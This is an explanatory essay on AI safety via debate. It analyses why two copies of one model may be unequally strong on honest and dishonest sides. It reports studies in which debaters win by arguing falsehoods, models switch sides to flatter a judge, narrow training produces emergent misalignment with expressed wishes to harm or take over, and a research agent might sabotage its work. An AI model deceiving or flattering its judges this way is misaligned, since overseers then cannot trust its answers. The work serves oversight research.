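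This version needs another condition because tiny errors in many predictions could add up to a wrong conclusion. The paper requires a number K such that changing the probability of every human verdict by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements then grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. Even with K = 1, the protocol as stated needs about 20 million samples to settle one disputed step. The constants behind that figure were chosen for a proof, not to make debate practical, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones.

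A question qualifies if a careful person could, given enough time, check a complete written argument for its answer. A long legal contract may qualify if people can judge it passage by passage. A hunch that a system has formed from millions of examples doesn't qualify unless the system can also write out reasons that people could check. A very large computation, such as counting the primes up to 1,000 bits, doesn't qualify if its full record is too long for anyone to produce.

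### Making the liar find the error

Writing out every step gives up much of what made debate attractive. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to recover the short debates of the 2018 proposal by changing who has to find the error. Alice, the prover, defends an answer, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely her claims are to be true.

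1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the question into a few subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, including how the subclaims depend on each other.
4. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged and says whether his probability is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a judge can check directly.

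Alice earns more the further Bob's probability is from the truth, but she loses if she is wrong about whether it is too high or too low. The middle rounds are scored by comparing Bob's new estimates with his earlier one, and only the final round uses human judgement. Later rounds have larger rewards, so Bob can't gain overall by lying at first and becoming honest later.

In the example with 100 steps, Bob can say that exactly one step is false but that he doesn't know which. He gives each step a 99% chance of being true while remaining certain that the conclusion is false. Alice then has to find a step where his estimate is badly wrong. If she picks a true step, he is off by only one percentage point, so she has to find the false one. If neither debater can find it, Bob wins, whereas Alice would win in ordinary recursive debate.

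A dishonest Bob could use the same method against an honest argument. Suppose all 100 steps are true and Bob again claims that exactly one is false. Alice can correctly say that his 99% estimate for any step is too low, but this earns her only a tiny reward, and Bob loses almost nothing despite his large error about the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if it meets this condition for every ε:

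If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

The argument with 100 necessary steps has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false. A claim that most studies support a drug can be much more stable. Suppose 60 of 90 studies support the drug. The majority disappears only if at least 15 of those 60 are wrong. If the 15 are chosen at random, each of the 60 has a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ = 1/0.25 = 4.

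The theorem treats the two roles differently. An honest Alice must know a stable way to break up the question and be able to answer every subclaim. She then earns at least a certain minimum on average, even if Bob has unlimited computing power. An honest Bob needs more computing power than the Alice he faces, but he doesn't need to know which subclaims are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe their computing power as comparable, but in their bound Bob's extra computation includes a factor of q·2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 1,536 for three subclaims and about 11 billion for ten, so the method is practical only when Alice uses a few subclaims per round.

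The proof builds Bob's strategy from many calls to Alice's, which Bob could make if he had a copy of her. This is an argument for using copies of one model. But Bob would also need a larger computing budget than Alice, so copies with equal budgets don't meet the theorem's condition.

The proof also doesn't give a way to obtain such a Bob. It uses a hypothetical procedure, which repeatedly corrects his estimates using the true answers, to show that a suitable strategy exists. Nobody could run this procedure on a hard question, because it requires the answers that debate is supposed to find.

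### Does refusing fragile arguments solve the problem?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their method rejects some true arguments. If every argument Alice can find for a true answer is unstable, she loses even though both debaters know she is right. They say this is unavoidable in their protocol because it can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

This may be a large loss. Barnes and Christiano had noticed that honest arguments can be long and can depend on nearly every step being right. In the honest physics arguments they examined, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in individual claims. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by short arguments or by arguments that tolerate errors. If they are right, prover-estimator debate avoids wrong answers to those questions mainly by not accepting any answer.

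Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that it is reasonable to distrust a conclusion that depends on many uncertain human judgements all being exactly right. Alice also needs only one stable argument, even if most arguments for her answer are fragile, and training would reward her for finding it. For mathematics, where every step matters, they suggest asking for proofs that a computer can check. They claim only to mitigate the problem of obfuscated arguments.

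Their reply is more convincing for some questions than for others. Scientific claims often have several independent kinds of support, so one mistake may not matter, whereas a computer program can fail because of a single bad line. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice could support her program with many overlapping tests, so that no single test is decisive. This would make the argument more stable, but only if the tests cover the ways the program might fail.

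The 2026 revision of the paper reports that the definition of stability in an earlier version caused an error in the main theorem, and replaces it. The examples above use the new definition.

A newer result suggests that the restriction to stable arguments is not just a weakness of one method. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob first checks whether her argument is too sensitive to errors, and if it is, she loses at once. Otherwise he chooses a subclaim at random, with higher probabilities for those that matter most, and they continue with that one.

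If Alice claims that 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single mistake would overturn the majority, so Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive. If she claims that two thirds support her when most do not, she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers she relies on. Bob can pick one of these at random and have at least a one in four chance of choosing a misdescribed paper. If his chance is at least 1/ρ in each round, his chance of catching a false answer after d rounds is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64, and about 190 repeated debates would catch the liar with 95% probability. Checking every claim in a tree with 99 branches at each of three levels would mean checking almost a million claims.

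Bob only has to understand the structure of the argument, so the guarantee holds however much computing power a lying Alice has. It also holds for each individual question, whereas the 2025 guarantee against lying provers holds only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues prove a matching limit. A protocol that can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts can't reliably check such an argument with substantially fewer than ρ^d verdicts. For the argument with 100 necessary steps and one round, that means on the order of 100 verdicts, which saves almost nothing over checking every step.

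Li and colleagues hope that a better protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by exploiting the limits on her computing power. They don't have such a protocol, and their own makes no use of the possibility that Bob is as capable as she is.

It may even be possible to do without an opponent, which would remove the need for two equally strong debaters. Li and colleagues describe a result by Chen, Kalai and Xi in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) in which a single system proves to a checker that it has carried out a computation correctly. The method needs a complete description of the computation in advance, and it works if the computation can tolerate errors in a small fraction of the human verdicts or if the verdicts follow a special algebraic pattern.

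### Finding the winning strategy in training

Training still has to find the honest strategy. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best response. They recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that he learns to respond to her current strategy before it changes.

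This is awkward if both debaters share weights, because every update to Bob also changes Alice. A frozen copy could play Alice while Bob trains, but then the two would no longer be exactly equal. Li and colleagues expect their protocol to be easier to train because each side's honest strategy is best whatever the other side does, but they offer no experimental evidence for this.

A developer would also need good reason to rely on the training. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The case requires that the agent has become good at debate, that skill at debate implies it is mostly honest, that it remains honest after deployment,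 and that the setting can tolerate some errors.

The theorems mainly support the link between playing well and being honest. To show that the agent does play well, the sketch requires guarantees that training explores enough different behaviour to find better strategies where they exist. It also requires training to continue during deployment, so that the agent doesn't gradually become less honest as its work changes. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues judge that the overall argument is "not strong with current techniques".

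Equal ability gives little protection if exploration fails. If a model never tries the honest argument that would defeat a certain lie, its copy is unlikely to try that argument either, so the lie keeps winning and training keeps rewarding it.

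## Why one model can be stronger on one side than on the other

Two copies of one network have the same general skill, but a debate gives them different jobs. One argues for the true answer and the other for a false one. One may speak first, or have to attack while the other defends. One may be arguing for the answer the network would have given without a debate. Any of these differences can make one copy more likely to win.

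A rough way to keep track of them is to write the honest side's lead in rating points as a sum:

L = G + T + O + R + B

G is the difference in general skill and T is the truth advantage. The other terms are what the honest side gains or loses from speaking order (O), from having to attack or defend (R), and from how well its answer fits the model's own beliefs (B). These effects may not simply add together, and a prompt that makes the model adopt a less able persona would require another term.

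Sharing weights sets G to zero but leaves the other four terms unchanged. Suppose arguing for the truth gives a debater a 100-point advantage, but the honest side loses 60 points from speaking order and another 60 from its role. The honest side is then 20 points behind and wins 47% of the time, so training rewards lying even though the debaters have identical weights.

### Speaking first or second

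The 2018 digit game isolates the effect of speaking order because Irving and colleagues used the same search procedure, with the same budget, for both sides. The procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, plays out many possible continuations and concentrates on the moves that have worked best so far. Without a debate, the judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% with four.

The honest side's win rate depended on when it moved:

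| Pixels | Liar must name its digit in advance | Honest side moves first | Honest side moves second | Difference in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | No | 67.4% | 81.5% | about 130 |
| 6 | Yes | 87.4% | 90.4% | about 50 |
| 4 | No | 51.0% | 68.4% | about 130 |
| 4 | Yes | 83.8% | 86.7% | about 40 |

The last column converts the win rates with the Elo formula. In the hardest version for the honest side, with four pixels and no commitment, it won only slightly more than half the time when it moved first.

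Irving and colleagues explain that any plan that wins for the first player is also available to the second, who can ignore the opponent's latest move and follow the same plan. The second player also chooses the last pixel knowing all the others. Moving last helps a liar most when it hasn't named a digit, because it can wait to see which wrong digit the pixels best support. That is probably why speaking order mattered less when the liar had to commit to a digit.

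Being assigned the weaker side may also change how a debater argues. Irving and colleagues note that a Go player who is behind has reason to start a risky fight, since losing by more is no worse than losing by a little. A debater who expects to lose might search for an unlikely but important argument, or gamble on a misleading one. Irving and colleagues suggest that a judge who gives graded scores could discourage such gambles, because the debater would then have reason to avoid moves that lower its expected score.

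Language models show an effect in the same direction, at least with one AI judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four models debate each other in every pairing, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument and also had the last word. Each pairing produced 290 debates, so a judge with no preference would have given the second speaker about 145 wins. In five of the six pairings, all but OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain.

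Human judges may instead favor the debater who speaks first. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues asked 369 people to read AI debates about detective stories and pick the culprit. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. People were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. In the debates without deliberate rhetorical tricks, the figures were 75% and 32%.

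These differences are large, but they may not come from speaking order. The experiment used only four stories, and the order was the same in every debate about a given story. The stories varied a lot in difficulty. Among the participants who explained their verdicts, 72% were right on the story about a missing quarterback and 29% on the one about a missing briefcase. If the two easier stories had one speaking order and the two harder ones had the other, the difference in difficulty could produce much of the gap.

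A handicap measured with one judge may not suit another. For example, giving the first speaker extra points might be fair when Claude 3.5 Haiku is the judge but unfair when the judges are people who remember the opening speech best.

### Setting the framework

Speaking order is easy to see and vary, but the advantage of deciding what the debate is about is harder to measure. In the human debates at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes and colleagues noticed that one debater often gained control of the framework the judge used to approach the question. A dishonest debater would break the problem down wrongly and then make claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer.

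A question much like the iceberg one asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. A dishonest debater could say that the bubble makes the cube bigger, that the air escapes as the ice melts, and that the water level must therefore fall. The first two claims are true, but the conclusion is wrong because a floating object pushes aside water equal to its own weight, whatever its volume. The air weighs almost nothing, so the level stays the same. To win, the honest debater has to persuade the judge to think about weight instead of volume, because just denying one of the claims isn't enough.

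Barnes and colleagues had the impression from practice debates that debates went worse when the dishonest side had presented a compelling case and the honest side could only attack it, and better when the honest side was the one building a case. They did not measure this effect. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had also warned the team about differences between attack and defence, which are well known in competitive policy debate.

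The team adopted three rules in response:

- Both debaters move at the same time.
- Both make a positive case for their own answer.
- Both get to attack the other's case.

These rules stop the liar from being the only one to propose a framework, but they don't make the two frameworks equally attractive. A correct but unfamiliar framework may lose to a familiar wrong one. The debaters' burdens also become unequal again as the debate narrows to a single objection, which one debater defends and the other resists.

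The judge also affects how hard it is to attack. Irving and colleagues want a debater to lose if one of its arguments is shown to be flawed, even if it made several others. This favours the attacker, especially a critic who also has the last word over a proposer. But they worry that people will find the rule unnatural. If a debater makes one moving point and one weak point, and the opponent shows that the weak point was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one. This would shift the advantage back to the debater with the more appealing case.

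The honest side may also have fewer tactics available. Liu and colleagues rewrote the arguments of one side, sometimes the true one and sometimes the false one, to include a rhetorical device: repeated appeals to the opening facts, extra length, jargon or a logical fallacy. Overall, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), but the results for each device separately were inconclusive. An honest debater can write at length or use jargon, but unlike its copy on the other side, it can't knowingly use a fallacy.

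The experiment probably overstates how well such devices would work in a real debate. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the trick.

### The same model with the true and the false answer

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) directly compared how well models argue for true and false answers. The questions were about science fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens (pieces of words) that only the debaters could read, not the judge. Each debater defended one of two answers over three rounds, and in each round both wrote up to 150 words at the same time. An automatic tool marked quotations that appeared in the story, so the judge could tell them from invented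 ones.

The researchers built 20 debaters from four language models. Some wrote several versions of each argument and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive, and some revised their arguments after reading critiques. The debaters competed in a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time. Each debater received one rating for arguing for the correct answer and another for arguing for the incorrect one.

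Models were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. The formula for L doesn't account for this difference because it simply adds the effects of skill and truth.

Khan and colleagues then had copies of the same model debate each other on a separate set of questions. More persuasive debaters led the judge to the right answer more often. With GPT-4-Turbo choosing the best of 16 arguments on both sides, the AI judge was right about 76% of the time and human judges 88%. By the Elo formula, the copy with the correct answer was about 195 points stronger before the AI judge and about 345 points stronger before human judges. The truth advantage therefore depends on the whole game, including the judge, so a developer can't measure it once for a model and rely on it elsewhere.

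The debaters were stronger on the honest side here, which is what supporters of debate want. But the rating gap may not arise only because truth is more persuasive. The debaters' training had rewarded honesty, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results would hold for deceptive models. A model that is reluctant to argue for a falsehood, or that partly concedes, makes the truth look more persuasive than it is. The model may lose that reluctance if debate training rewards it for winning from either side.

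In Khan and colleagues' consultancy experiments, a single model argues for one answer and the judge hears no opponent. When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, consultants improved more with incorrect answers than with correct ones, and judges became less accurate. The researchers suggest that the models started out poor at defending wrong answers and that selection let them explore deceptive approaches. In debate, the same kind of selection favoured the truth, so having an opponent seems to matter. The debaters could also support their claims with verified quotations. The researchers point out that without these, a liar could invent a different story in which its answer was correct.

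Even the honest copy was far from a perfect debater. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the correct answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

### Arguing for what the model believes

A model that has read the story will usually believe the correct answer, so the 2024 experiment can't separate the effect of truth from that of belief. Carro and colleagues studied belief with questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. One is whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction.

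The researchers started with 300 questions and asked each of four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for a clear position on each question five times. They took the most common answer as the model's belief, then reworded the question to see whether the model gave the same answer. They discarded every question on which any model was inconsistent, which left 145. "Belief" here means a stable answer, and the researchers describe this measure as relatively weak.

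In simultaneous debates, the models' overall ratings were +111 for o3, +13 for Claude Sonnet 4, −35 for GPT-4o and −88 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four had higher ratings when arguing for their own position than when arguing against it. This effect could be as large as the difference between models. When speakers took turns, o3's overall rating was about 100 points above Claude's, but the two were almost equal when each argued for its own position. Claude fell behind overall because it did much worse when arguing against its own position. The gap between the two sides was relatively small for both o3 and Gemini, so it doesn't seem to depend simply on how strong a model is.

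Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared pairs of arguments by the same debater on the same question, one for the debater's belief and one against it, without being told which was which. It tended to rate the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though debaters won less often with them.

Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes people more effort and leads to longer, more elaborate stories, which may seem higher in quality. They are unsure whether this applies to AI systems.

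A simpler explanation is that the judge favored positions it already agreed with. In simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same position on a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of which debater defended it. Many of the dilemmas, such as whether a student should look up answers during an online exam, have a conventional answer. If the debaters and the judge all held the conventional view, a debater arguing for its own belief was also arguing for the judge's, and could win even with the weaker argument. The advantage would then come from agreeing with the judge, and a judge with different opinions could reverse it.

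Which explanation is right matters for honesty. Debate rewards models for saying what they believe if sincere arguments are more persuasive in themselves, but it rewards flattery if models win by agreeing with the judge. The models behaved as if they expected agreement to win. When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose character conflicted with the models' beliefs and then let the models choose a side, they often switched to the side that this judge would prefer. They rarely switched without a description of the judge. The actual judge had instructions to be objective, so models that switched gave up the side on which they tended to be more persuasive.

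### When both copies believe the same falsehood

If sincerity does make arguments more persuasive, it helps the side defending the true answer only when the model's belief is true. Two copies of one model start with the same beliefs. When those beliefs are wrong, the copy defending the false answer is sincere and the copy defending the true answer has to argue for something it doesn't believe, so the belief term B favors the false answer.

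Suppose a debater gains 100 points of strength from arguing for the true answer and 150 from arguing for the answer the model believes. When the model believes the true answer, the honest side is 250 points ahead and wins 81% of the time. When the model believes the false answer, the honest side is 50 points behind and wins 43% of the time. If the model is right about 80% of questions, the honest side wins 73% of debates overall. But on the questions the model gets wrong, where people most need debate to correct it, training pushes it further towards its mistake.

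Nobody has measured how large this effect is on questions with known answers. It may be small when evidence can settle the question, because a decisive quotation persuades the judge whether or not the debater believes the answer it is defending. Defending an answer it doesn't believe might also lead a model to evidence it would otherwise have missed. The high ratings that GPT-5-chat gave to arguments against the debater's belief suggest that models can argue competently for positions they don't hold. The danger is greater when the judge shares the model's mistaken belief, because the debater defending the correct answer then has to overcome the judge's belief as well as its own.

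### What randomizing can and cannot equalize

Researchers usually deal with these inequalities by swapping or randomizing. Khan et al. and Arnesen et al. both had each pair of debaters swap answers and argue every question again. This works well for comparing two different models, but it achieves nothing between two copies of one model, because the same network argues for the easier answer either way.

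Randomizing speaking order does help. Let σ be the Elo formula that turns a lead into a chance of winning. Suppose the honest side would be L points ahead without any effect of order, and that going second is worth O points to either side. If each order is equally likely, the honest side's average chance of winning is

½ [σ(L + O) + σ(L − O)]

This is above one half whenever L is above zero, no matter how large O is. So randomizing the order keeps the average reward pointing in the right direction, as long as going second helps both sides equally.

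The effect of speaking order makes the reward weaker and noisier. With L = 100 and O = 200, the honest side wins 85% of debates when it goes second and 36% when it goes first. The average is about 60%, compared with 64% if order had no effect. The verdict of a single debate includes the full effect of order, but debating the question in both orders would remove most of this bias.

When debaters make their statements simultaneously, neither gains extra information by going second, but a judge still has to read one statement before the other. Khan and colleagues found strong order biases in AI judges, so they had the judge read each transcript twice, with the debaters' positions swapped. The swap is easy when neither speech replies to the other within a round. In a debate where the speakers take turns, swapping the speeches afterwards would put replies before the arguments they answer.

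Using the same model on both sides doesn't change which answer is easier to defend on a particular question. Suppose the honest side wins 90% of debates on one question and 30% on another. A model can learn to behave differently on different questions, so it may become more truthful on the first and more deceptive on the second, even though the honest side's average win rate of 60% looks acceptable.

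In the digit game, for example, when the liar had to name its digit and the debaters revealed six pixels, most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. The rules therefore kept an honest debater from disproving an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would be white. Letting debaters reveal black pixels might have solved this, but alternating who moved first wouldn't have.

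## Why a language model playing characters is not like a Go program

The idea of putting one network on both sides comes from board games. In chess, shogi and Go, programs that played only against themselves became stronger than any person. A language model that argues with itself is also one network on both sides, but what it does on each side depends on the text it receives, and that text can change which character it plays.

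### One player, two colours

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues explained in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). For each board position, the network gives every possible move a probability (*p*) and predicts the result of the game (*v*), from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search then tries out continuations, 800 per move during training, and produces an improved set of move probabilities (*π*). The network starts with random parameters, and training repeats four steps:

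1. The program plays a game against itself, using the search to choose moves for both players.
2. The rules determine the result, *z*.
3. Training adjusts the network so that *v* moves closer to *z* and *p* moves closer to *π*.
4. The adjusted network plays the next game.

Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the quantity that training reduces is

(z − v)² − π · log p

The first part is the error in the predicted result. The second part shrinks as the network gives more probability to the moves that the search preferred. Neither part depends on which colour was to move. AlphaZero always plays with its latest parameters, so both players use the same weights. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, generated games with the best version so far and replaced it only when a newer version beat it by a set margin.

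One network can play both colours because the program always presents the board from the point of view of the player to move. Some inputs mark that player's stones, others mark the opponent's, and one gives the player's colour. Finding a good move is therefore nearly the same task for Black and White. In a match against AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero won 31 of 50 games with White and 29 of 50 with Black.

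A player's chances of winning can depend on which colour it plays. In chess, White moves first. Against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 25 of its 50 games as White but only 3 of its 50 as Black, and drew the rest. Black was harder to win with, even though AlphaZero was equally good in both sets of games.

Irving and colleagues treat AlphaZero as a working example of debate, with the rules of Go in place of the human judge. In 2018, conversational programs were far below human level, so board games were the best available evidence that this kind of training could surpass human ability.

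### A weakness that self-play left in place

Even in Go, playing against a copy has limits. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a separate network, the adversary, to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. The adversary trained in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. With less than 14% of the computation spent on training KataGo, it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by playing moves that led KataGo to lose a large ring-shaped group of stones. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of the time.

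Most amateurs can beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs. KataGo was far above human level and still had a weakness that it had never learned to exploit or defend. Idealized self-play would settle at a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit, and some had argued that cycles like this should fade in real games as players become more skilled.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against an attack on the Go program KataGo. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the attack to its training games. The researchers ran nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and built a Go program with a different type of network. New adversaries beat all three defences. After the nine rounds, an adversary trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation won 81% of games against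 it, even when the defender used enough search to play at a superhuman level.

Since changing the type of network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. An opponent with the same strength and the same way of reasoning may give a program little reason to explore unfamiliar positions. They haven't shown this, but debate could have the same problem. An honest debater that learned to refute every lie its copy told could still lose to a lie its copy never tried.

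DeepMind had already moved away from plain self-play for StarCraft II, a video game in which strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Its program AlphaStar (2019) trained against a league of current and past agents with different weights. Some of these agents were trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents.

In games, self-play can produce very strong players, but it doesn't ensure that they can handle every opponent. The same limit would apply to debate even if language models were exactly like Go programs.

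### When a change of side is a change of character

The colour a Go program plays is a small part of its input, whereas a language model in a debate is given its side as an instruction, such as "argue that the butler did it". The model uses such text to infer who is speaking.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues gave a well-known account of chatbots as role-players in 2023. Marks and colleagues proposed a recent version of the idea, the persona selection model, and they trace the idea to several writers from 2022 onwards. They compare a language model to an author. In one of their examples, a model continues a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model has David write a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to keep track of two people whose aims conflict.

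One network can argue with itself, just as an author can write both sides of a quarrel. But an author doesn't make every character equally clever, and a network trained to predict text has likewise learned to make each speaker about as able as that speaker would be. Marks and colleagues point out that models with only this training can write high-quality code but often don't, because high-quality code isn't always the most likely continuation. The ability is in the weights, and the context affects how much of it the model uses.

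Later training encourages the model to use its full ability when it speaks as the helpful Assistant, but its performance still varies. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning tended to get worse at the same time. The panic may not have caused the worse reasoning, since a hopeless position could cause both. Either way, a network choosing Go moves has no obvious counterpart to this kind of variation.

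Playing a role also changes the patterns inside the network. Anthropic reports that in three different models, these patterns varied most by how closely the character resembled the Assistant. Evaluators, consultants and analysts were close to it, while ghosts, hermits and leviathans were far away. A critic checking a proof might therefore stay close to the Assistant, and a debater defending a falsehood might move further from it. This is a guess, because evaluators and ghosts aren't the same as honest and dishonest debaters.

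The characters can also influence one another. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant that Claude would calculate a probability with dice, and tails meant that it would help poison a city's water. Asked to write the next word of the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same pattern appeared across many versions of the test, while the model before Assistant training usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had influenced what the model wrote as the user. Similarly, an assistant told to defend a falsehood might do so half-heartedly.

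A defender of shared weights could answer that barristers argue for either side without becoming different people. Marks and colleagues consider a similar possibility, in which one persona acts out others. A faithful actor plays every part as well as it can, while an unfaithful one lets its own aims distort the performance. If a model debates like a faithful actor, switching sides changes only the arguments it makes, and the comparison with Go still holds. Whether a model debates this way is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models.

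### How training one character can change another

During training, the weights change after every batch of debates, so the characters change too. Much of the evidence about such changes comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests also led it to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. This result, which Marks and colleagues discuss at length, is an example of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly elsewhere.

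One explanation, from the persona selection model, is that training a model to give a certain reply makes it more like the sort of character who would give that reply. A person who slips security holes into a customer's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so training a model to do this makes it more likely to play a malicious character, including in conversations about other things.

Two studies of models' internal activity support this explanation. Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that grew stronger after such training and also appeared when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. The model behaved worse when they directly strengthened the pattern and better when they suppressed it. Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar patterns, which they called persona vectors, for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency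 to make things up. Both training data and an instruction at the start of a conversation could strengthen or weaken these patterns.

This last finding matters when the honest and dishonest debaters share weights, because they differ only in their instructions and in the text so far. If instructions and training act on the same internal patterns, an update that makes the dishonest debater more likely to mislead may also change the honest one.

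None of these experiments trained models to debate. The researchers trained models on narrow sets of bad answers, changed prompts or altered internal activity directly, so any conclusion about debaters is an inference. Debate also rewards good habits, such as quoting accurately and finding real errors, so its overall effect on a model's character could be smaller than in the insecure-code experiments, or even the opposite.

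The wording of the instructions may matter a great deal. If the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same examples no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, not to bully. A debater told to defend a false answer is also doing what it was asked to do, so rewarding it for winning may teach it that it is good at playing a liar.

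In free-choice debate, a debater that chooses a false answer and wins is rewarded for a lie nobody asked for. This resembles training a model to write insecure code that nobody requested. Marks and colleagues make a related prediction about a model that has to keep its instructions secret. Training it to claim ignorance should make it more willing to lie in general, while training it to say that it can't reveal them should not. The persona account therefore suggests that a successful lie might do more damage to the model's character in free-choice debate than in debate with assigned sides, even though free-choice debate doesn't require lying. This prediction matters only while debaters can still win by lying.

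### False positions, persuadable judges and different starting points

Neither colour in Go is the dishonest one, but a player who claims to be winning from a lost position is defending something false. AlphaZero would still play that side as well as it could. It has no habit of honesty to overcome, and it can't misreport anything because both players see the whole board. Defending a falsehood therefore doesn't spoil the comparison by itself. A language model has learned from human writing how liars talk, and its later training has discouraged it from talking that way. Both can affect how well it argues for a false answer.

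Go is also scored differently, by fixed rules that count stones and territory, so the result doesn't depend on how a player comes across. A player can still win by a trick. Wang and colleagues trained another adversary that got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game when the formal rules gave the adversary more points. It won 99.9% of games this way, even though it was very bad at Go.

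When one language model plays both sides of a debate, one character can still have an advantage over the other. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. A judge with this bias would favor a character who says what the judge wants to hear. AlphaZero also played 21 million training games of Go, each scored automatically, and people could never judge that many debates. Irving and colleagues therefore suggest training a model to predict human verdicts. Debaters would then be rewarded for arguments the predictor scores highly, even where it is wrong about what convinces people.

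AlphaZero starts from random parameters, so before training it is equally bad at playing either colour. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that although one algorithm learned chess, shogi and Go, each game needed its own network, and a network trained for chess can't play Go well. Marks and colleagues contrast language models with Go networks, noting that a Go network that learned from random parameters had no human characters to draw on, so its goal-directed behaviour can't come from simulating one.

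Unlike a Go program, a debater starts as a language model that can play many characters, and its developers have usually put a lot of effort into training the helpful one. The honest side may therefore play a well-practised character while the dishonest side plays one with less training. Or the dishonest side may draw on the many skilled deceivers in fiction and history. In either case, having the same parameters doesn't guarantee that the two sides start out equally capable.

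This difference might fade with enough training. Marks and colleagues describe mixed evidence about whether later training teaches new abilities or mostly brings out old ones. In one study, language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes. In another, small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect that much more later training could make models less dependent on characters, though they hadn't noticed this happening during 2025. Very long debate training might then produce something closer to AlphaZero, which plays either side at full strength. That would make the debaters more equal, but it would also remove any advantage the honest side got from the Assistant's character.

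Finally, a Go program is used for the task it trained on. AlphaZero searched for longer in its matches than in training, but it was still choosing moves in a game. A debate-trained model usually gives only its opening answer, without the rebuttals and cross-examination that took up most of its training. Those parts of training still affect users because they shaped the shared weights. A change of character that began while the model was playing the critic could show up in an ordinary answer, with no opponent to object. Irving and colleagues mention that a model could simulate debates before answering, which would make its use more like its training but require more computation.

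### Equal capacity, unequal use

The honest side's lead in rating points was earlier a sum of general skill (G), the truth advantage (T), speaking order (O), role (R) and belief (B). Characters add one more term:

L = G + T + O + R + B + P

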